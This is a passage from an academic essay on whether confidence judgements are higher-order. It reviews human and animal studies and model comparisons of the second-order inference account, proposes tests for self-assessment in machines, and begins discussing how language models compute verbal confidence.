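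The second-order model may not predict this gain. Its equations represent the key press only as "right" or "left". Wokke and colleagues' participants could choose "red" while the dots were still on the screen, and that silent choice would give them the same information before they moved. If their ratings really improved after the press, they may have used cues from the movement itself, such as hesitation or a pull towards the other key. Those cues would still be evidence about their own decision, but Fleming and Daw's formula has no term for them.

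### Interfering with the motor system

If people use their movements as evidence, disturbing the motor system should change their confidence. Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, tested this in two experiments by applying transcranial magnetic stimulation to the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. The technique activates a small area of cortex with magnetic pulses through the skull. Stimulating the area that represented the response a person had not chosen reduced confidence in correct responses. It also reduced metacognitive capacity, but did not change performance on the visual task.

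This result is causal, and a readout of purely sensory evidence can't explain it. On a second-order account, the pulse made the choice look more conflicted than it was. But the human premotor cortex might hold part of the decision variable, as the monkeys' LIP neurons seem to, and a pulse there would then change that variable directly. In that case X_conf would be a disturbed version of X_act, and the person would not need to infer anything about herself.

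Findings on movement and confidence don't fit together well. *Revealing subthreshold motor contributions to perceptual confidence* reports that people were more confident on trials with a partial motor activation, one too weak to produce a response, whether it was on the side of the response they gave or on the other side. The paper suggests that people may treat a partial activation as an error they caught in time, which makes them surer of the final answer. The premotor pulses, by contrast, raised confidence on the chosen side and lowered it on the other.

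*Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation-Induced Motor Cortex Activity Influences Visual Awareness Judgments* reviews several related experiments. In one, participants made an irrelevant key press between seeing a stimulus and rating how clearly they had seen it. Ratings were higher when the press fitted the main task's response scheme, but it seems not to have mattered whether the press matched the participant's own answer. Another study, which used continuous reports, found no evidence that metacognitive efficiency or confidence depended on whether people made an overt response.

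That null result is the most direct evidence against a large action effect, although people who make no overt response may still choose silently. Partial activations and premotor pulses have opposite effects, which is a separate problem. If any movement raises confidence, choosing changes confidence for reasons unrelated to working out whether the choice was right. Support for the second-order model would require an effect that depends on which response the person made and helps to separate correct choices from errors. Wokke and colleagues' gain and the premotor result come closest, but neither is large or specific enough to settle the question. If people use second-order inference, the small effects suggest that X_act and X_conf are closely coupled or that people have usually chosen silently before they rate their confidence.

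### Confidence that changes while accuracy stays the same

Brain damage and temporary inactivation can also separate choice from confidence. In 2014 Armin Lak, Kepecs and colleagues silenced the rat orbitofrontal cortex, the area Kepecs had recorded from. The rats chose as accurately as before, but how long they would wait for a reward no longer properly reflected their confidence. In 2013 Yutaka Komura and colleagues silenced the pulvinar, a visual part of the thalamus, in monkeys. The monkeys categorised the stimuli as well as before but opted out of more trials.

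Similar evidence comes from people. In 2014 Fleming and colleagues compared 7 patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, 11 with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 healthy volunteers. The three groups did equally well on a perceptual task, but the prefrontal patients had a lower meta-d'/d' ratio. On a memory task, their ratio was normal.

A noisy readout predicts the same results as a separate confidence system that damage can switch off. Noise that enters after the choice lowers the ratio without changing any choices. Damage to a brain area that carries the evidence to the rating, stores it for a second or keeps the confidence thresholds steady could therefore impair confidence without affecting the choice. A stricter criterion alone could explain the monkeys' behaviour, because an animal that requires stronger evidence before it gives up the sure option will opt out more often.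 The prefrontal patients' normal memory ratings suggest separate routes for perception and memory, but both routes could be readouts.

Experimenters can also change confidence without changing accuracy in healthy people by choosing stimuli that exploit the positive evidence bias. This bias is a milder form of the Max rule, in which people give too much weight to evidence for the chosen option when judging their confidence. In their study of the bias, Samaha and Denison (2022) point out that researchers usually locate it in perception or in the decision, but that nobody had ruled out an origin after the decision.

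Damage with the opposite effect, impairing choices but sparing confidence, would be more informative. Suppose extra noise enters between the evidence and the key press, doubling σ_act to 2, while the rating still uses the original evidence with σ_conf = 1. The viewer would be right only 69% of the time, but X_conf would favor the other option on about two thirds of her errors and only 9% of her correct choices. Confidence read from X_act, or from a noisy copy of it, could not show this pattern. The closest reported case is blind insight.

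The human stimulation studies also have a replication problem. In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues reported that magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex impaired people's awareness of how well they were seeing. Daniel Bor and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment in 2017 and found no impairment. Others have since questioned whether Bor's analysis had enough statistical power to detect one.

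### Fourteen models on three data sets

The experiments so far each tested one prediction. Shekhar and Rahnev instead fitted 14 models to the choices and ratings from three large data sets and compared how well each fit. As far as they knew, nobody had fitted the second-order model to real data before, although Fleming and Daw had published it six years earlier.

They scored the models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and only the differences in score between models are meaningful.

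| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59 | 20 | 45 |
| Trials per person | 3,500 | 2,800 | 1,600 |
| Task | Are there more Xs or Os in a grid? | Which way does a striped patch tilt? | Which way do the dots move? |
| Levels of difficulty | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| When people rated | After the choice | With the choice | With the choice |
| Best model | Lognormal metacognitive noise | Lognormal metacognitive noise | Positive evidence |
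| Second-order model | Third of 12 | One of the three worst of 14 | One of the three worst of 14 |

The lognormal model, in which the confidence thresholds vary from trial to trial, performed best in the first two experiments. The positive evidence model, which works like the Max rule, performed best in the third but ranked near the bottom in the other two. A model that adds a visibility term did well in both experiments with more than one level of difficulty. It assumes that people also consider how easy the display looks, whatever answer it seems to support. Shekhar and Rahnev then combined the visibility term with lognormal noise. This hybrid had the best AIC score in Experiment 3 and the second best in Experiment 2, where it did not differ significantly from the lognormal model.

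In Experiment 3, confidence ratings did not form the usual X-pattern. People became more confident as the motion got clearer, even when they were wrong. Shekhar and Rahnev suggest that participants could see how scrambled the dots were and used this as a cue. The striped patches in Experiment 2 provided less of this kind of cue because the overall contrast of the display stayed constant, and confidence in errors fell as the task got easier, as usual.

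The second-order model scored third best in Experiment 1, but that ranking is hard to interpret. It was 219 points behind the lognormal model and 94 behind CASANDRE, while half the models were over 1,000 points behind. (Shekhar and Rahnev's discussion puts it second, but their scores put it third.) However, when they allowed different people to follow different models, they estimated that the second-order model described no more than 1% of the population.

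In Experiments 2 and 3, it and the Bayesian readout both did badly, perhaps mainly because they use the same rule for turning evidence into a rating. Shekhar and Rahnev let both models take the difficulty of each trial into account. As the earlier X-pattern calculation showed, a viewer who knows the difficulty should be more confident in her errors when the stimulus is strong. People showed this pattern in Experiment 3 but not in Experiment 2. Both models reproduced it in Experiment 3, but they were poor at reproducing how accurately people chose.

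The comparison therefore tested two claims at once, that X_conf is a separate variable and that people convert it into an exact probability. Xue and colleagues' results already counted against exact probabilities. Experiment 1 had a single level of difficulty, where the conversion hardly matters, and the second-order model did much better. A fairer test of whether X_conf is a separate variable would put confidence thresholds directly on it. Jang and colleagues' model does this, and it ranked second in Experiment 2 but only ninth in Experiment 3.

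Shekhar and Rahnev also tested their method by simulating data from each model with known parameters, then checking whether fitting all the models to the data recovered the right model and parameter values. They could not recover the second-order model's correlation ρ in any of the three experiments. The two sources of noise can affect the data in partly similar ways, so ratings from a simple task aren't enough to determine how tightly choice and confidence are coupled. With one level of difficulty, the method also tended to pick Pleskac and Busemeyer's two-stage model when the data came from the second-order model. Jang and colleagues' model was even harder to identify, which makes its second place in Experiment 2 less meaningful.

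Shekhar and Rahnev reply that their method almost never confused either model with the models that fitted best, so poor identification is unlikely to explain why these two fitted worse. They conclude that the results cast doubt on separate signals for choice and confidence, which is fair for the versions they fitted. But in two of the three experiments, people gave their choice and confidence in a single response, so their ratings couldn't take a completed key press into account. The second-order model's most distinctive prediction therefore had little chance to improve its fit.

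The second-order model did capture differences between people in the meta-d'/d' ratio well. Shekhar and Rahnev compared each person's ratio in the data with the ratio that the fitted model produced, where a slope of 1 would mean that the model reproduced those differences. In Experiment 2, the slope was 0.69 for the second-order model and 0.49 for the winning lognormal model, although in Experiment 1 the lognormal model did better, with 1.04 against 0.81.

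For many participants, a pure readout was enough. Adding lognormal noise to the readout significantly improved the fit for only about 54% of people, averaged across the experiments. Adding post-decisional evidence helped 4 of 59 people in Experiment 1, none of the 20 in Experiment 2, and 23 of 45 in Experiment 3. It did not help any of the 12 people in the first two experiments whose ratios were above 1, although late evidence was the natural explanation for such ratios. These tasks had no time pressure, so people may have used all the available evidence before they answered. Some of the 12 high ratios could also be due to chance.

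### A brain signal as a tie-breaker

Brain recordings might separate the models if ratings and choices can't. *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*, a 2026 eLife preprint, takes this approach with a moving-dots task. Fourteen people did 2,160 trials each. They pressed a key for left or right within 1.5 seconds. The dots kept moving until they rated their confidence on a six-point scale from "certain left" to "certain right", so they could reverse their first answer. They had 3 seconds to give the rating in some blocks and 0.7 seconds in others.

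The preprint compares four diffusion models. In the two single-process models, the evidence total that settled the choice keeps accumulating afterward and determines the rating. In the two distinct-process models, a new total starts from a point that doesn't depend on where the first one ended. One model of each kind stops after a certain time, and the other stops when the total reaches a confidence boundary.

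The boundary versions clearly fitted the behaviour better, by an average of 28.5 points on the Bayesian information criterion, a score similar to AIC. But the one-process and two-process models could not be distinguished from behaviour alone. The distinct-process model was ahead by only 3 points, and it was worse at reproducing how well people's ratings separated their correct choices from their errors.

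Researchers broke the tie between the models with the centro-parietal positivity, a voltage over the top and back of the head that rises as a person accumulates evidence. They had not used this signal to fit any of the models. From about half a second before the first key press, it was larger on trials that people later rated with more certainty. The single-process model reproduced this difference because its bound for choosing falls over time, so a slow choice ends with less evidence than a fast one and gets a lower confidence rating. The distinct-process model predicted almost no difference because its second total doesn't depend on how much evidence the first total had at the moment of choice.

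The "distinct process" in this preprint is a second run of accumulation on the same dots. Unlike Fleming and Daw's second-order inference, it doesn't use the key press as evidence or rely on beliefs about the viewer's own reliability. The preprint likens the two because neither has access to how strong the evidence was at the moment of choice. The second-order viewer can't inspect X_act, but her X_conf is still correlated with it. In the worked example with ρ = 0.5, when the dots go right and she presses "right", an X_act of 2 gives an average X_conf of 1.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.97. An X_act of 0.2 gives an average X_conf of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.87. A brain signal that tracked X_act would therefore predict her later confidence even before she pressed the key. The EEG result rules out a process that starts afresh, but not a separate variable that shares some of the first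 one's noise.

One of eLife's two reviewers makes a similar objection. In the reviewer's view, the recordings show that confidence draws on the state of the evidence before the choice, but not that one continuous process produces both the choice and the confidence. A separate process could receive a readout of the decision and combine it with other cues, such as response time, motor conflict or attention. The preprint tests a model that passes information from one process to another, and that model matched the brain signal poorly, but the reviewer regards it as only one version of the separate-process idea.

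The first reviewer also notes that the EEG comparison rests mainly on how similar the simulated and recorded curves look, with no overall measure of the mismatch. The second argues that a diffusion model doesn't generate predictions about brain signals, and that the distinct-process model was bound to miss the early effect because nothing connects its two phases. That is a strong objection to treating the EEG comparison as a test between two otherwise equal models. The single-process model also made a wrong prediction. The recorded signal was larger when people had to rate quickly, but the model predicted it would be smaller.

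Its fitted parameters are also odd, because evidence accumulated more than twice as fast after the choice as before it (1.69 against 0.75), even though the dots had not changed. The preprint suggests that people gave more weight to the later evidence. The first reviewer points out that people typically gave their rating only about a quarter of a second after the first key press, so a quick readout of a nearly finished decision would look much the same.

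### Settling choice and confidence together

All the models so far allow the choice to come before the rating. *Contrasting Probabilistic and Intentional Accounts of Confidence in Perceptual Decisions*, a 2026 preprint, tests an alternative in which both happen at once. This model has a separate accumulator for each combination of choice and confidence, such as "left, sure" and "left, unsure". The first accumulator to reach its bound determines the choice, the confidence and the response time together. The model has no later stage in which the viewer could notice which key she had pressed and revise her confidence.

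The preprint compares this joint model with a hierarchical model, in which a process separate from the decision estimates the probability that the choice is correct. The joint model fit the data better on a moving-dots task in which people had an incentive to report their confidence well, and the hierarchical model fit better on a brightness task without incentives or feedback. The preprint concludes that people may compute confidence differently depending on what a task demands.

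That may be true, but the two tasks differed in their stimuli as well as their incentives, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Evidence for the hierarchical model also doesn't necessarily support second-order inference, because a process could estimate the probability of being right from X_act alone. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by running one task with and without incentives and asking for the rating before the key press on some trials and after it on others.

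## When a self-assessment counts as higher-order

A judgement is higher-order if it is about one's own decision or mental state, rather than only about the external thing being judged. Fleming places certainty about the dots in a world-centred frame of reference and confidence in one's own answer in a self-centred one. A rating can be worded as a judgement about oneself even if the process that produces it deals only with the dots.

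When researchers call confidence higher-order, second-order or metacognitive, they can mean any of three things. The rating may come from a later stage that takes the decision stage's activity as input. It may rest on separate evidence, at least some of which the decision did not use. Or the viewer may represent her own decision as possibly mistaken and use that representation to work out how far to trust the decision. Only a representation of one's own decision meets the definition above, and a system could have a later stage and separate evidence without representing its decisions.

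### A copy, a second look and a stranger's answer

Suppose the viewer's rating comes from a noisy copy of X_act. The copy is processed at a later stage, but it contains no information about the dots that X_act lacked. Whether the rating is about her decision depends on how she uses the copy. If she only compares it with a fixed threshold, she is judging the dots again with worse evidence. If she also considers which key she pressed, she is using her decision as a clue to evidence she has lost. In the earlier example, knowing which key she pressed raised her confidence from 0.5 to 0.76 when the copy favoured neither direction. Her confidence can never fall below 0.5 here, so she can represent her decision as fallible but never conclude that it was probably wrong.

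A later stage of processing can begin before the decision is finished. Li and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network*, simulated a circuit in which "confidence neurons" detect how steeply the activity of decision neurons rises, so confidence forms while the decision is still under way. The simulated activity has the typical features of confidence in people and animals. The circuit monitors the decision but needs no information about how often such decisions turn out wrong.

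A viewer who has pressed the key for "right" may look at the stimulus again and conclude from this separate evidence that "right" was the wrong answer. If she has kept all the earlier evidence, she needs her key press only to identify which answer to grade. So although her judgement sounds like a representation of her decision as mistaken, it is about the answer, however anyone arrived at it.

Tom, who grades the viewer's answers from his own impression of the dots, treats her key press as the product of a fallible process and needs a belief about how noisy that process is. His assessment differs from a self-assessment only in that the decision isn't his. The second-order formula has no term for whose decision it is, so if the viewer's rating of her own choice is higher-order and Tom's rating of it is not, the formula can't explain the difference.

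### Networks that bet on other networks

A small network that bets on another network's output is harder to classify. *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) uses such networks to model an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who had proposed betting as a test of awareness. After each answer, participants, including GY, a patient with blindsight, placed a high or low bet that it was right. If betting measures awareness, someone who answers well but bets badly has knowledge that she doesn't know she has.

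Each model has a first-order network that does the task and a second-order network that produces a high or low bet. In two of the three simulations, the first-order network learns to reproduce its input at its output, and the most active output units give its answer. The second-order network has comparator units that each compute the difference in activation between one input unit and the matching output unit. A weighted sum of these differences determines the bet. During training, the second-order network learns to bet high when the first-order network is right and low when it is wrong.

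The third simulation models a gambling task with four decks of cards. The second-order network reads the first-order network's hidden units (the layer between input and output) and learns to bet high when the chosen card will win. Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012), in *Higher order thoughts in action*, call this design a "hidden unit-reader". The second-order network is probably only a later stage of processing. Pasquali and colleagues themselves hold that it does not represent the accuracy of its knowledge, because both networks lie on the same causal chain. A simpler reason to doubt that it does is that it could bet well by learning that one deck usually wins, which is a fact about the deck rather than about the first network's accuracy.

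The comparator design has a better claim to being higher-order, especially in the second simulation, which used letter strings generated by an artificial grammar. Pasquali and colleagues first trained both networks on random patterns. They then reset the first-order network, froze the second-order network, and trained only the first-order network on the letter strings. Because the second-order network was frozen, it could not have memorised which strings called for a high bet, but its bets still tracked correct answers. In their view, it had "conceptually learned to judge the first-order networks' accuracy".

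The percentages of high bets below follow from the counts that Pasquali and colleagues report.

| Who is betting | Answers correct | High bets among correct answers | High bets among errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GY, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 16% | 23% |
| Networks, clear input | 80% | 63% | 23% |
| Networks, degraded input | 78.5% | 37% | 9% |
| Networks, grammar, short training | 72% | 51% | 30% |
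| Networks, grammar, long training | 98% | 65% | 25% |

The networks' share of advantageous bets (high on correct answers, low on errors) fell from 66% with clear input to 48.5% with degraded input, which Pasquali and colleagues compared to GY's poor betting on faint stimuli. But this score mixes sensitivity with bias. GY's bets on faint stimuli carried no useful information, while the networks' bets on degraded input still separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. The networks had become more reluctant to bet high. Timmermans and colleagues later found the same thing in a signal detection analysis and acknowledged the mismatch with GY, though they cite other work in which patients who used finer scales also kept their sensitivity and were merely cautious.

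The last row shows a different limit. After long training, the first-order network was right 98% of the time, but the second-order network bet low on 36% of trials, even though 96% of the answers on those trials were right. An agent with an up-to-date estimate of its own reliability would have bet high on nearly all of those trials. The frozen second-order network detects how much the output differs from the input, but it has no estimate of how often a difference of that size now accompanies a wrong answer.

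The comparator network is a later stage, and its evidence is partly separate. Everything it receives comes from the same input, but the pattern of differences contains detail that the first-order network discards when it chooses an answer. Timmermans and colleagues report that early in training the second network was already at its most sensitive when the first had barely begun to distinguish signal from noise, a little like blind insight. It is less clear whether the second network represents a decision as fallible. Its training target was accuracy, which counts in favour, but it has no model of the first network's reliability. Timmermans and colleagues also point out that it computes everything in one step and cannot influence the network it monitors.

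### The argument for second-order inference

The case that second-order inference is higher-order, in the sense of representing one's own decision as fallible, has five steps:

1. A judgement is higher-order if it represents one's own decision as something that may be mistaken.
2. The viewer cannot inspect X_act, and X_conf does not contain everything that X_act could tell her about the dots.
3. Her confidence should therefore depend on how likely she was to press the key she pressed, given X_conf and each direction the dots might have taken.
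4. To work out that likelihood, she has to estimate X_act from beliefs about σ_act, σ_conf and ρ, which describe her and not the dots.
5. People, or some machines, do arrive at their confidence in this way.

The first premise is a choice about words. The second can be false, as it is for a perfect accumulator, and the third follows from Bayes' rule. The evidence for the fifth is weak, since experimenters have found only small effects in people.

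The fourth premise is the weakest, because a viewer could produce the right ratings without working anything out. In the earlier example, she should doubt a "right" choice whenever X_conf falls below −0.6. Someone who had learned that number by trial and error would doubt the same choices without having any beliefs about herself. Fleming and Daw describe a model of error detection by Holroyd and colleagues that learns similarly, by assigning values to combinations of situations and actions. After training, an unsuitable action has a negative value, which produces an error signal as soon as the model takes it. A learner that recorded its success rate for every combination of X_conf and key press would end up with exactly the confidence the second-order formula gives.

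Fleming and Daw point out that their viewer derives these combinations from a model of how her actions come about, rather than storing them. The difference shows when her reliability changes. In the table below, only the noise in X_act varies, while σ_conf stays at 1 and ρ at 0.5.

| σ_act | Choices correct | She should doubt "right" when X_conf is below | Confidence in "right" at X_conf = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
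| 0.7 | 92% | −1.6 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 84% | −0.6 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 75% | −0.2 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 69% | 0 | 0.50 |

If a sleepless night doubles σ_act from 1 to 2, a viewer who knows how tiredness affects her choices can immediately stop relying on her key press. A viewer who has only stored the number −0.6 will keep using it until she learns a better one from feedback. The fourth premise therefore holds only for a viewer who adjusts to new information about herself before relearning from feedback.

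### Simple circuits

Kepecs and Mainen, who studied the rats that waited for a reward, accept that confidence judgements may count as higher-order, but argue that elementary neural computations available to a wide range of species can produce them. Fleming and colleagues summarise Kepecs and Mainen's model as one that treats confidence as a readout of the decision.

A later stage can indeed be very simple. This doesn't refute the argument for second-order inference, because a circuit's simplicity is little evidence of what its activity represents. Once the parameters are fixed, even second-order confidence is just a rising curve that shifts left or right with the key press, and a few neurons could store it. The objection does count against inferring a self-model from good confidence ratings alone, or from a rat's waiting times.

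### Metacognition without thoughts about thoughts

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, objects to defining metacognition as second-order because, she argues, this settles a theoretical question by definition and hampers research. She prefers to define it functionally, as a set of abilities for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity. The Greek prefix "meta-" doesn't support the second-order definition either, since it meant "after" or "over", not "about".

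Proust distinguishes conceptual metacognition, which relies on beliefs about oneself, from procedural metacognition, which relies on feelings such as uncertainty. These feelings come from unconscious cues, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind. An agent can act on the feelings without representing its mental states as mental states. In one study she describes, children aged three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects. Their explicit confidence ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't. But when they had remembered a pair correctly, they looked longer at the smiley faces that stood for high confidence.

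She also cites an experiment by Goupil and Kouider, who hid a toy in one of two boxes and let infants of 12 and 18 months point to one. The toy was out of reach, so the experimenters could measure how long each infant kept searching. Persistence depended on whether the infant had pointed correctly as well as on the delay since the hiding. Proust takes this as evidence against an explanation by memory strength, which she says would predict an effect of delay alone. That inference seems hasty, because memory strength can vary even at the same delay. A first-order readout would therefore also predict longer searches after correct choices, as it does for the rats.

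Her point about definitions is sound, but it concerns only the word "metacognition". Even if the infants were monitoring their own memory, the experiments don't settle whether they represented their choice as something that might be wrong.

Rules for animal research also conflict with the second-order model. Proust sets out seven rules from the psychologist Robert Hampton for crediting an animal with metacognition. Four concern the task, requiring for example that the animal can regulate its main response, such as by declining a test, and does better by doing so. The other three exclude certain explanations, including that the animal is reacting to its own behaviour, such as hesitation or a slow response. In the second-order model, however, a person's own behaviour is evidence about her decision, and the gain that Wokke and colleagues found after a key press may have come from cues such as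 hesitation. An experimenter who applied the rules strictly could therefore discard the behaviour that would best support the model.

### Doubt about the answer or about the reward

The philosopher Peter Carruthers interprets the animal experiments in first-order terms. As his critic Proust presents his view, feelings of uncertainty, surprise and curiosity are attitudes towards the world. They motivate an animal to look for information, much as fear motivates it to flee, but the animal learns nothing from them about the quality of its perception or memory. A starving bee can be curious about where the nectar is without having any concept of knowledge. Carruthers and Ritchie asked what an uncertain animal feels bad about. It might be the chance that its answer is wrong, but it might equally be the chance of missing a reward.

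Proust replies that reward alone can't explain the data. Kepecs's rats waited for different lengths of time after the same odour, depending on whether they had chosen correctly. In another experiment, monkeys earned tokens for classifying displays and lost all of them after a mistake. They could cash in their tokens before answering, but then had to wait through an unpleasant delay, and they did so mostly when they were uncertain. Proust concludes that the monkeys combined their uncertainty with the size of the possible loss.

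These findings rule out the explanation that the animals only learned which stimuli are rewarded, but they are compatible with Carruthers's reading. The same odour produces a different internal x on different trials, and an x near the boundary can indicate that a reward is unlikely just as easily as that the choice is probably wrong. The monkeys needed an estimate of how likely they were to lose their tokens, and a readout of the evidence provides one. Even a rat that gave up waiting after its own later evidence contradicted its choice could be responding to the low chance of reward at that port.

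Carruthers also worries that a looser definition would make metacognition trivial, because any system that predicts and corrects its own processing would qualify, including the motor system. Proust answers that metacognition guides a whole agent's decisions about cognitive tasks through conscious feelings, which the agent can use or ignore. This answer makes the question harder to settle for machines, because there is no agreed test for whether they have conscious feelings.

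### Two systems

Shea, Boldt and colleagues set a less demanding criterion in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*. They distinguish metacognitive information, which is only a correlation, from metacognitive representation. When a population of neurons encodes the length of a line, for instance, the spread in their firing rates correlates with how reliable the encoding is. That spread becomes a representation of reliability when the brain uses it for control, such as by giving the visual estimate less weight.

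Shea and colleagues propose that people have two forms of metacognition. System 1 metacognition is implicit, controls processes within one individual and exists in many animals. System 2 metacognition is explicit, probably unique to humans, and makes some metacognitive signals available for report, so that two people working together can give more weight to whoever has the better view. On their account, an animal that declines a hard test may be responding automatically to an internal signal without having worked out what the signal means.

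On this account, a representation can be about one's own processing without being explicit. With machines, there is also a risk of the reverse, an explicit report that isn't about the machine's own processing. A language model that writes "70% sure" produces something that looks like system 2 metacognition, but the words alone don't show that the report is based on any signal about the model's processing. The log-probabilities of its answers carry metacognitive information if they correlate with accuracy. By Shea and colleagues' standard, they represent reliability only if the model uses them for control, for example to decide whether to check an answer.

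### Judging oneself from outside

Fleming and Daw describe rating one's own performance as computationally equivalent to inferring another actor's. A critic could reply that this counts against calling self-rating introspection. If a person works out how good her choice was in the same way an observer does, from the choice and some other evidence, then she knows herself only as an outsider would.

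The best answer is from Shea and colleagues, who point out that the learning processes in a person's head have direct access to signals there, such as the variability of her neural responses, the time a process took to finish, or competition between two responses, but not to signals in anyone else's head. The viewer and Tom could therefore use the same type of inference with different inputs. Shea and colleagues also distinguish direct-access models of confidence, which use the information behind the decision or some property of it, from inferential models, which use external cues such as response times. A person can time her own responses from the inside or by watching them from the outside, but Tom can only watch them from the outside.

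Better access doesn't guarantee better judgement, though. In the second-order model, close coupling hides errors, so Tom could spot more of the viewer's mistakes than she does if his impression is as good as hers and shares none of its noise. Showing that a system has inside knowledge of its decisions therefore requires testing whether its ratings contain information that outsiders lack, rather than whether it rates better than they do.

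### The pattern a machine would have to show

If a machine answers questions and gives a probability that each answer is right, experimenters can study it in ways they can't study people. They can record its internal state, rerun it from exactly the same state with one thing changed, and damage one component at a time.

To count as higher-order, a machine's confidence should carry information beyond its decision variable. An experimenter can test this by predicting from the decision variable whether each answer is right, then adding the machine's confidence and checking whether the predictions improve on new questions. Neither a pure readout of the decision variable nor a noisy copy of it can improve them. The test can mislead if the experimenter measures the wrong variable. If a language model splits its probability between "Paris" and "the French capital", the log-probability of either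 wording understates the support for the answer. Confidence that reflected the total would then seem to contain extra information, even though it was only a readout.

The machine should sometimes rate its own answer below an alternative, and on those questions the alternative should be right more often. The first requirement rules out the simplest first-order model, and the second rules out a noisy copy of the decision variable that contradicts the choice by chance. Language models often pick their words at random in proportion to probability, so a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3 will produce the less likely one on 30% of attempts. A pure readout would correctly give that answer 0.3, below the alternative's 0.7, so the test should use only answers that the decision variable favoured. Even then, a machine could pass by considering the question a second time.

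For a self-assessment to count as higher-order, the machine's own choice should change its confidence while the other evidence stays fixed. For comparison, the experimenter can insert an answer and tell the machine that a random process picked it. A random answer carries no information about the evidence, so it should leave the machine's probabilities for the possible answers unchanged, whereas the machine's own answer should shift them. This test excludes a perfect accumulator, whose choice adds no information. It also excludes a machine that raises its confidence in any answer already given, because it would do the same for the random answer.

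Confidence should also adjust when the machine is told that its reliability has changed. The experimenter could add noise to the component that chooses answers, leave the other evidence intact and tell the machine about the change. The machine's own answer should then influence its confidence less, without further training, just as the viewer's key press lost its influence when σ_act rose. A general drop in confidence is not enough, because a Bayesian readout also lowers its confidence when it is given a higher noise level for its evidence. This test excludes a machine that has only stored its success rates.

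If a self-assessment is higher-order, it should be possible to alter answers and confidence separately. Impairing only confidence, as Lak, Costa and colleagues did in rats, shows little because this would be possible whenever confidence is produced at a later stage than the answer. Pasquali and colleagues chose not to model blindsight by cutting the connections between their two networks because that would obviously have separated betting from performance. As with brain damage, it is more informative if the answers get worse but the ratings still pick out errors better than the damaged decision variable could. That requires a separate route from the evidence to the rating.

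The following table applies these five tests to ideal versions of the systems discussed so far.

| System | Extra information | Error detection | Effect of own choice | Change in reliability | Worse answers, intact confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure readout | No | No | No | No | No |
| Noisy copy with fixed thresholds | No | No | No | No | No |
| Second look, all evidence retained | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
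| Noisy copy with the second-order formula | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate evidence with stored success rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate evidence with the second-order formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another machine grading the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are identical, which is again the problem of inference from outside. The remaining test is therefore whether an outside reader, given the same question and answer, judges the answer as well as the machine does. This test excludes machines that judge their answers only by what anyone could see, such as how obscure the question is. But an outsider with independent knowledge may do better than a machine with real inside access, so a fair comparison needs a reader of similar ability, trained on which of the machine's answers were right. The machine passes if its ratings still improve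 on that reader's predictions. A pure readout could also pass, because the outsider can't see its decision variable either.

### Which tests are necessary, and whether any are sufficient

If any later stage counts as higher-order, none of these tests is necessary, and a circuit like Li and Wang's would qualify. If a higher-order assessment must draw on separate evidence, extra information is necessary. Error detection is good evidence of extra information, but a system can have that information without detecting its errors, since a weak second source may never outweigh the first.

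If higher-order means representing one's own decision as fallible, the two most important tests are how the machine's own choice affects its confidence and how its confidence responds to a change in reliability. But passing them is necessary only when the machine has an incomplete record of what drove its answer. With a complete record, its own choice should have no effect on its confidence, however good its self-model. Experimenters can make the record incomplete by deleting the machine's intermediate work and leaving only the answer. Extra information and error detection aren't necessary on this view, as the noisy copy with the second-order formula shows.

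Someone who thinks that a higher-order judgement must be introspective will also insist on the comparison with an outside reader. Proust, and Shea and colleagues, ask whether the machine uses signals about its own processing to control what it does next, which none of the six tests measures directly. A machine that declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong would partly meet Proust's definition, even if its confidence were a pure readout. For Carruthers, such behaviour would not be enough, because it can rest on attitudes that are entirely about the world. The test of changed reliability comes closest to answering him, since the new information is about the machine and not about the questions.

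No single test is enough to show that a system represents its own decision, because for each test, some system that doesn't can pass it. The strongest combination of evidence is that the machine's own choice affects its ratings, that this effect shrinks when the machine learns its choices have become less reliable, and that its ratings are better than an outside reader's. But engineers could build a machine that passes all six tests by attaching a grader to an answering component and giving the grader the question, the answer, the component's internal activity and a note about the component's current reliability. On Fleming and Daw's account, the grader would do everything self-evaluation requires. Whether it was judging its own decisions depends on whether the two components count as one system, and no pattern of ratings can settle that.

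A more practical problem is that a machine trained on many examples of changed reliability could learn the right adjustment for each kind of change, just as the viewer could learn the number −0.6. The tests therefore provide evidence only when they use kinds of change that were absent from its training.

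## What experiments on language models have found

Researchers can read and change every number inside an open language model, so these tests are easier to run on one than on a person or a rat. Some of the most detailed experiments come from Dharshan Kumaran and others at Google DeepMind. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced where a model's stated confidence comes from in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) then claimed in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that language models "spontaneously implement a second-order confidence architecture". Daw, who devised the second-order model with Fleming, is a co-author of that paper.

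### Log-probabilities as the decision variable

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Most of the experiments below used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely token. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Researchers often divide this sum by the number of tokens, because otherwise long answers would score worse just for being long.

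The log-probabilities are the natural candidate for X_act, since they determine what the language model writes. X_conf is then the internal quantity underlying what it later reports about the answer. It can state a confidence, such as "Highly likely", or answer yes or no when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. If the first-order model holds, both kinds of report are readouts of the log-probabilities.

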